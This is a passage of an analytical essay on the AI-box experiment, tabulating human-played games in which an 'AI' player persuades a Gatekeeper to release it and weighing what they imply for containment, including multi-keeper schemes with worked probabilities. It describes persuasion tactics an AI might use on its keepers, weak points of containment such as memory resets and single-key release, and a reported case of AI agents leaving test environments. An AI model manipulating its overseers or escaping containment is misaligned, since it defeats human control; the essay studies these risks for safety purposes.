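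Most of the effect also wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's influence on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Similarly, when SoundLogic, the Gatekeeper who lost to Tuxedage, was later asked whether he stood by his decision, he said that after a fair bit of thought he did not. He suggested that the game had put him through a "let the AI out of the box phase". A temporary effect can still be enough to free the AI, because the Gatekeeper has to agree only once.

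## What do this game and the others show about keeping an AI in a box?

People other than Yudkowsky have reported about forty games. Justin Corwin played the AI in 26 of them, apparently in 2002, and according to LessWrong Wiki's *AI boxing* he persuaded many of his Gatekeepers, but not all, to release him. Unlike Yudkowsky, whose opponents had come to him, Corwin approached his opponents himself, and he set no time limit.

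A commenter on Tuxedage's 2013 post recalled what seems to be the same series, but called their memory extremely fallible. As they remembered it, the only Gatekeeper to hold out was a fundamentalist Christian woman who thought the field of artificial intelligence was immoral and refused to discuss release after a certain point. This fits Tarwedge's explanation of his own defeat, that he should never have started discussing release. The commenter also remembered that hostile AI characters got out faster on average than the others, which, if true, means that a quick release is not evidence that the AI was safe.

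### The games by other players

Later players seem to have forgotten Corwin. In September 2013 Tuxedage believed that only he and Yudkowsky had won as the AI, until a reader pointed him to a win by a LessWrong user who had since deleted their account.

Tuxedage played the AI six times that year and won three. About a year later, a log by a user called Khoth was circulating. *Gatekeeper Victory AI Box Reflection* describes how the LessWrong user Double lost in 2022 with a strategy devised for that game. In 2024, a user called datawitch reported losing as Gatekeeper to Ra, who lives with them.

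| Date | AI player | Gatekeeper | Winner | Public log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 (apparently) | Justin Corwin | 26 people he approached | AI in many games, not all | none known |
| before September 2013 | a user who later deleted their account | not named | AI | none known |
| before September 2013 | MileyCyrus | Dorikka | Gatekeeper | yes |
| January 2013 | Tuxedage | MixedNuts | Gatekeeper | no |
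| 2013 | Fjoelsvider | Tuxedage | Gatekeeper | no |
| 2013 | Tuxedage | SoundLogic | AI | no |
| 2013 | Tuxedage | DEA7TH | AI | no |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | Alexei | Gatekeeper | no |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | anonymous | Gatekeeper | no |
| late 2013 | Tuxedage | anonymous | AI | no |
| by July 2014 | Khoth | not named | disputed | yes |
| 2015 | pinkgothic | Tarwedge | AI | yes, partly reconstructed |
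| 2022 | Double | DaemonicSigil | Gatekeeper | not known |
| 2024 | Ra | datawitch | AI | no |

The disputed entry came up in the comments on pinkgothic's post. A reader called lmm said that Khoth's approach had apparently won once, but an anonymous commenter, who seems to have been the log's author, replied that it had not. Either way, the approach was hardly persuasion. It was apparently to leave the Gatekeeper sitting there, judging by pinkgothic's reaction, which was that it cheated the spirit of the game but took admirable nerve not to check on the other player.

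Without Corwin's series and Khoth's log, each side has six wins. This doesn't show that the odds are even, because the table leaves out an unknown number of games. One of these is MixedNuts's second win as Gatekeeper, which came after the January 2013 game against Tuxedage. Players have little reason to report a dull game in which the AI stayed in its box. In *I played as AI in AI Box and it was generally frustrating*, the AI player lost to an anonymous Gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting and would not write a summary.

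However, someone who asked for public logs in 2013 was told that there were quite a number, all of them Gatekeeper victories. One was Dorikka's *AI Box Log*, in which MileyCyrus failed to get out. AI players who win tend to keep their methods to themselves, so a newcomer who read only the logs would have thought that the AI never escapes. Someone who read only the announcements might have thought that it usually does, a mistake Alexei admitted to making. He challenged Tuxedage partly because he was amazed at how many AI players had won, and then found out that there were fewer than he had thought.

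The players also choose themselves. One would-be Gatekeeper complained in 2013 that there were too many Gatekeepers and too few AI players, and Tuxedage chose his opponents by taking the highest bidders. People who will pay hundreds of dollars to play are not typical of people in general, and especially not of the staff of an AI laboratory. SoundLogic wanted to play because he could not imagine what kind of argument might move him, which he saw as a glaring hole in his knowledge. The anonymous Gatekeeper who beat Tuxedage in September wanted to confirm that winning was trivial.

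Higher stakes may also help the Gatekeeper. Tuxedage beat SoundLogic with 40 dollars at stake, then lost to two Gatekeepers who had paid 300 dollars to play and would have owed 750 if they had let him out. Yudkowsky's defeats also came in his expensive games. But Alexei, one of the Gatekeepers who beat Tuxedage, had other advantages. He had negotiated a rule change that let him, rather than the AI player, decide the facts of the setting. If Tuxedage argued that 150,000 people died for every day he stayed in the box, Alexei could reply that in this world nobody died. Alexei also had to leave as soon as the two and a half hours were up, and Tuxedage thought he might have won with more time.

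The players' forecasts were a poor guide. Tuxedage gave himself a 90 percent chance against Alexei and 85 percent against the anonymous Gatekeeper, and lost both games. Pinkgothic expected to lose and won. Alexei and the anonymous Gatekeeper had put Tuxedage's chances at 2 percent and below 1 percent. Both won, but said afterwards that they had come close to giving in. Alexei concluded that being unable to think of an argument that would persuade him was a terrible way to estimate how likely he was to be persuaded, which is the lesson Yudkowsky designed the game to teach.

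Tuxedage doubted that he had changed any minds about boxing, because most of his opponents had accepted before playing that a real AI might beat them (Alexei put the chance at 99 percent). He also could not tell whether he was good at the game and had been unlucky twice, or had been lucky before and had impressed Gatekeepers who wanted to think well of what they had paid for.

### What publication added

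Pinkgothic's game is the only undisputed AI win in this record that outsiders can read. The logs contain assurances that pinkgothic would keep them private, but the two players later agreed to publish them. The account appeared first on Google+, a little over a month before it reached LessWrong. When pinkgothic learned that they had misjudged Yudkowsky's attitude to publication, they left the mistaken paragraph in place and added a correction above it, so that readers could see how the misunderstanding had arisen.

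Pinkgothic published the account mainly because people had hinted for years that winning might be easy with one simple trick, and they thought it was time somebody showed a full example. They also hoped that readers would develop what they called antibodies to this kind of appeal, or at least notice that they had none and avoid situations where someone could exploit that. Pinkgothic did not think that antibodies would make an Oracle AI safe to keep.

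There is some evidence that knowing the AI player's methods in advance helps a Gatekeeper resist them, at least when a person plays the AI. The anonymous Gatekeeper said that Tuxedage had used a creative exploit that forced him to take the discussion personally, and that he recognised it only just in time. He thought there was a large chance he would have given in if Tuxedage had not described his general approach in earlier posts. Tuxedage agreed that he lost because of these posts. He had published only advice, not logs, but this was enough for an alert opponent to guess what was coming.

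However, recognising one approach does not protect against the next. A commenter on Tuxedage's post said that people who can defeat one tactic come to think they can defeat the tactician. Pinkgothic had the same worry about their own log. They thought they had delivered a powerful argument badly, and strongly hoped nobody would take it for the best version. Yudkowsky's second reason for secrecy, given in 2002, was that he did not want anyone else to know "the human root password". Pinkgothic's log contains a plea that worked on Tarwedge but that plenty of readers can resist when they are only reading it, so it is not such a password, whatever Yudkowsky meant by the phrase.

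Yudkowsky's first reason for keeping transcripts secret was that readers would say the argument would not have convinced them. Entirelyuseless, who wrote the highest-scoring comment on pinkgothic's post, did say this, but still expected somebody else to open the box. A commenter had predicted this response in 2013, while arguing with Tuxedage's supporters about secrecy. The commenter argued that people might be too proud to admit an argument would work on them, but could still admit it would work on some hypothetical Gatekeeper, who was the one who mattered.

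Other readers changed their views by different amounts. Bryan-san thought that the post raised the probability of a sane person of average intelligence letting an AI out from low to very high, which is a large change to base on one game. Lmm still did not believe the result and said they were confused, but accepted that it seemed to be real, which they had not accepted about the secret games. Dragon, a well-meaning AI in the web serial *Worm* whose creator left her in shackles, had already convinced a reader called bekkerd that they would open the box. Another commenter noted that a hostile AI would also want to look like Dragon.

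Lmm's reaction is perhaps the most useful of these, because it separates two doubts that were hard to tell apart while the logs were secret. Before 2015, a sceptic could doubt that the wins had happened as reported. Now that sceptics can read pinkgothic's log, they have to explain how a determined Gatekeeper could lose to an argument with such obvious flaws.

### From one Gatekeeper to a real box

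In this game, an amateur who expected to lose persuaded a determined man to open the box through typed messages. A real AI that is more persuasive than an amateur could presumably do the same, and could try it on many people. So one person's resolve to refuse is a weak way to contain an AI.

One true case is enough to establish the first step, so the missing success rate matters less here. The second step is easier to accept now than in 2015, because Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2026 that AI systems shifted people's opinions further than elite human debaters did. It is more doubtful whether Tarwedge's position resembles a real keeper's.

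The Gatekeeper knew that releasing the AI would harm nobody. A person who gives in during a game loses only the game, and perhaps a little pride. But an imaginary AI also has nothing real to offer. LessWrong Wiki lists ways a real one might try to get out: it could offer its keeper enormous wealth, say that it needs outside resources to cure all diseases, or predict a disaster that then happens and claim that it could have prevented it. One commenter on Tuxedage's post expected that calculations about huge stakes might sway them in reality but not in the game, where no such stakes existed. Low stakes therefore make it easier for the Gatekeeper to give in but also weaken the AI's case, and it is hard to say which matters more.

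Tarwedge was also an old friend and roleplaying partner. Yudkowsky had warned about roleplaying as early as July 2002, when Anders Sandberg thought of trying the game with his gaming group. Yudkowsky asked anyone who did so to report it as roleplaying, because both sides in a roleplaying game should have a fair chance, while one side in the experiment might turn out to have none. Pinkgothic's game falls somewhere between the two. The players had told stories together for years, but Tarwedge had set out to win, whereas a partner who only wanted a good story would have let the AI talk.

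The rules did not let the gatekeeper use the most ordinary defence, which is to wait. A commenter on *I played as AI in AI Box* said they would often tell a real AI that it sounded plausible, but that they would think about it overnight and run it by some other smart people. Forbidding this was fair enough for testing whether one person can hold out alone, but it makes the game a poor test of any arrangement in which gatekeepers can take their time and consult others.

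Some of the other defences have awkward side effects. LessWrong Wiki's list of containment measures includes periodically resetting the AI's memory, which should stop it from building up a plan or a relationship with its keepers. In pinkgothic's closing speech, the AI asked whether Tarwedge had already done this. A project that used this defence would have to either admit it or lie when its AI asked the same question.

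### More than one keeper

*The AI Box Experiment* is a forum discussion that Byzantine Laser started among players of a science-fiction roleplaying game. A contributor called Arenamontanus passed on a colleague's counterexample of real prisoners, many of whom presumably argue for their release, though very few get out that way. They face a system that can check decisions and punish disloyal guards, which is much harder to persuade than one person. Byzantine Laser added that a prisoner who wins over the guard on the cell block still has to pass a guard at the front door who has never met him, and suggested giving control of an AI's links to the outside world to people who have little or no contact with it. Another contributor, Decivre, observed that prison therapists talk to inmates all day but do not carry the keys.

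A commenter called Unnamed on Tuxedage's post proposed a more elaborate scheme. Several gatekeepers would have to agree to release the AI, some of them hidden from the AI and even from each other. There would be compulsory breaks, and readers would check the transcripts for lies. Separate copies of the AI, with no shared memory, would talk to separate gatekeepers. The replies were sceptical, because a clever enough AI might keep up the pressure across the breaks or work out what its other copies would say. One critic compared the whole project to choosing a good chain for a bear that shouldn't be in the house. Another commenter compared it instead to wearing a seat belt as well as driving carefully.

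Some invented figures show how much extra keepers could help. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a boxed AI has a 1 percent chance of persuading its keeper in any one conversation, and that the conversations are independent. The chance that it gets out at least once in 100 conversations is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63,

or about 63 percent. A keeper who looks nearly perfect on any given day is a poor bet over a working year.

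If release needs the consent of two keepers, each with a 1 percent chance of giving in and each judging independently, the chance of release is 1 in 10,000 per conversation and about 1 percent over 100 conversations. If the second keeper gives in half the time when the first does, the chance rises to 0.5 percent per conversation and about 39 percent over 100. If the second always follows the first, the chance over 100 conversations is 63 percent, the same as with one keeper.

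The scenario that pinkgothic and Tarwedge agreed on is close to this last case, because requiring a countersignature from staff who completely trusted the gatekeeper's judgement would hardly have slowed the AI down. Two keepers who read the same moving plea, or who have the same training and boss, would also tend to make the same mistake. Byzantine Laser's guard at the front door is valuable because he has not been listening to the AI.

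The conversations may not be independent either. If one person in a hundred always gives in and the other 99 never do, a single keeper who talks to the AI a hundred times poses a risk of 1 percent, but a hundred keepers who each have a key and talk to it once bring the risk back to 63 percent. Yudkowsky's opponents and Tuxedage's differed enough in stubbornness for this to be a concern. Adding keepers reduces the risk if all of them must agree to open the box, but increases it if any one of them can open it alone.

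None of this helps if the AI can get out without anyone's consent. Arenamontanus pointed out that a keeper might free the AI without opening the box, by running a program for it on a connected computer or following advice that looked harmless. The 2002 rules excluded such escapes because the argument was not about them. In his essay *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky gives the standard reply to people who want to box a superintelligence, which is that it would persuade them to let it out or do "something even more creative than that". In 2026 OpenAI reported that AI agents had left their test environments by technical means, without persuading any Gatekeeper, which bears on the second possibility. No one has tested whether a real AI could change the mind of a person who has the right to release it and has firmly decided not to.
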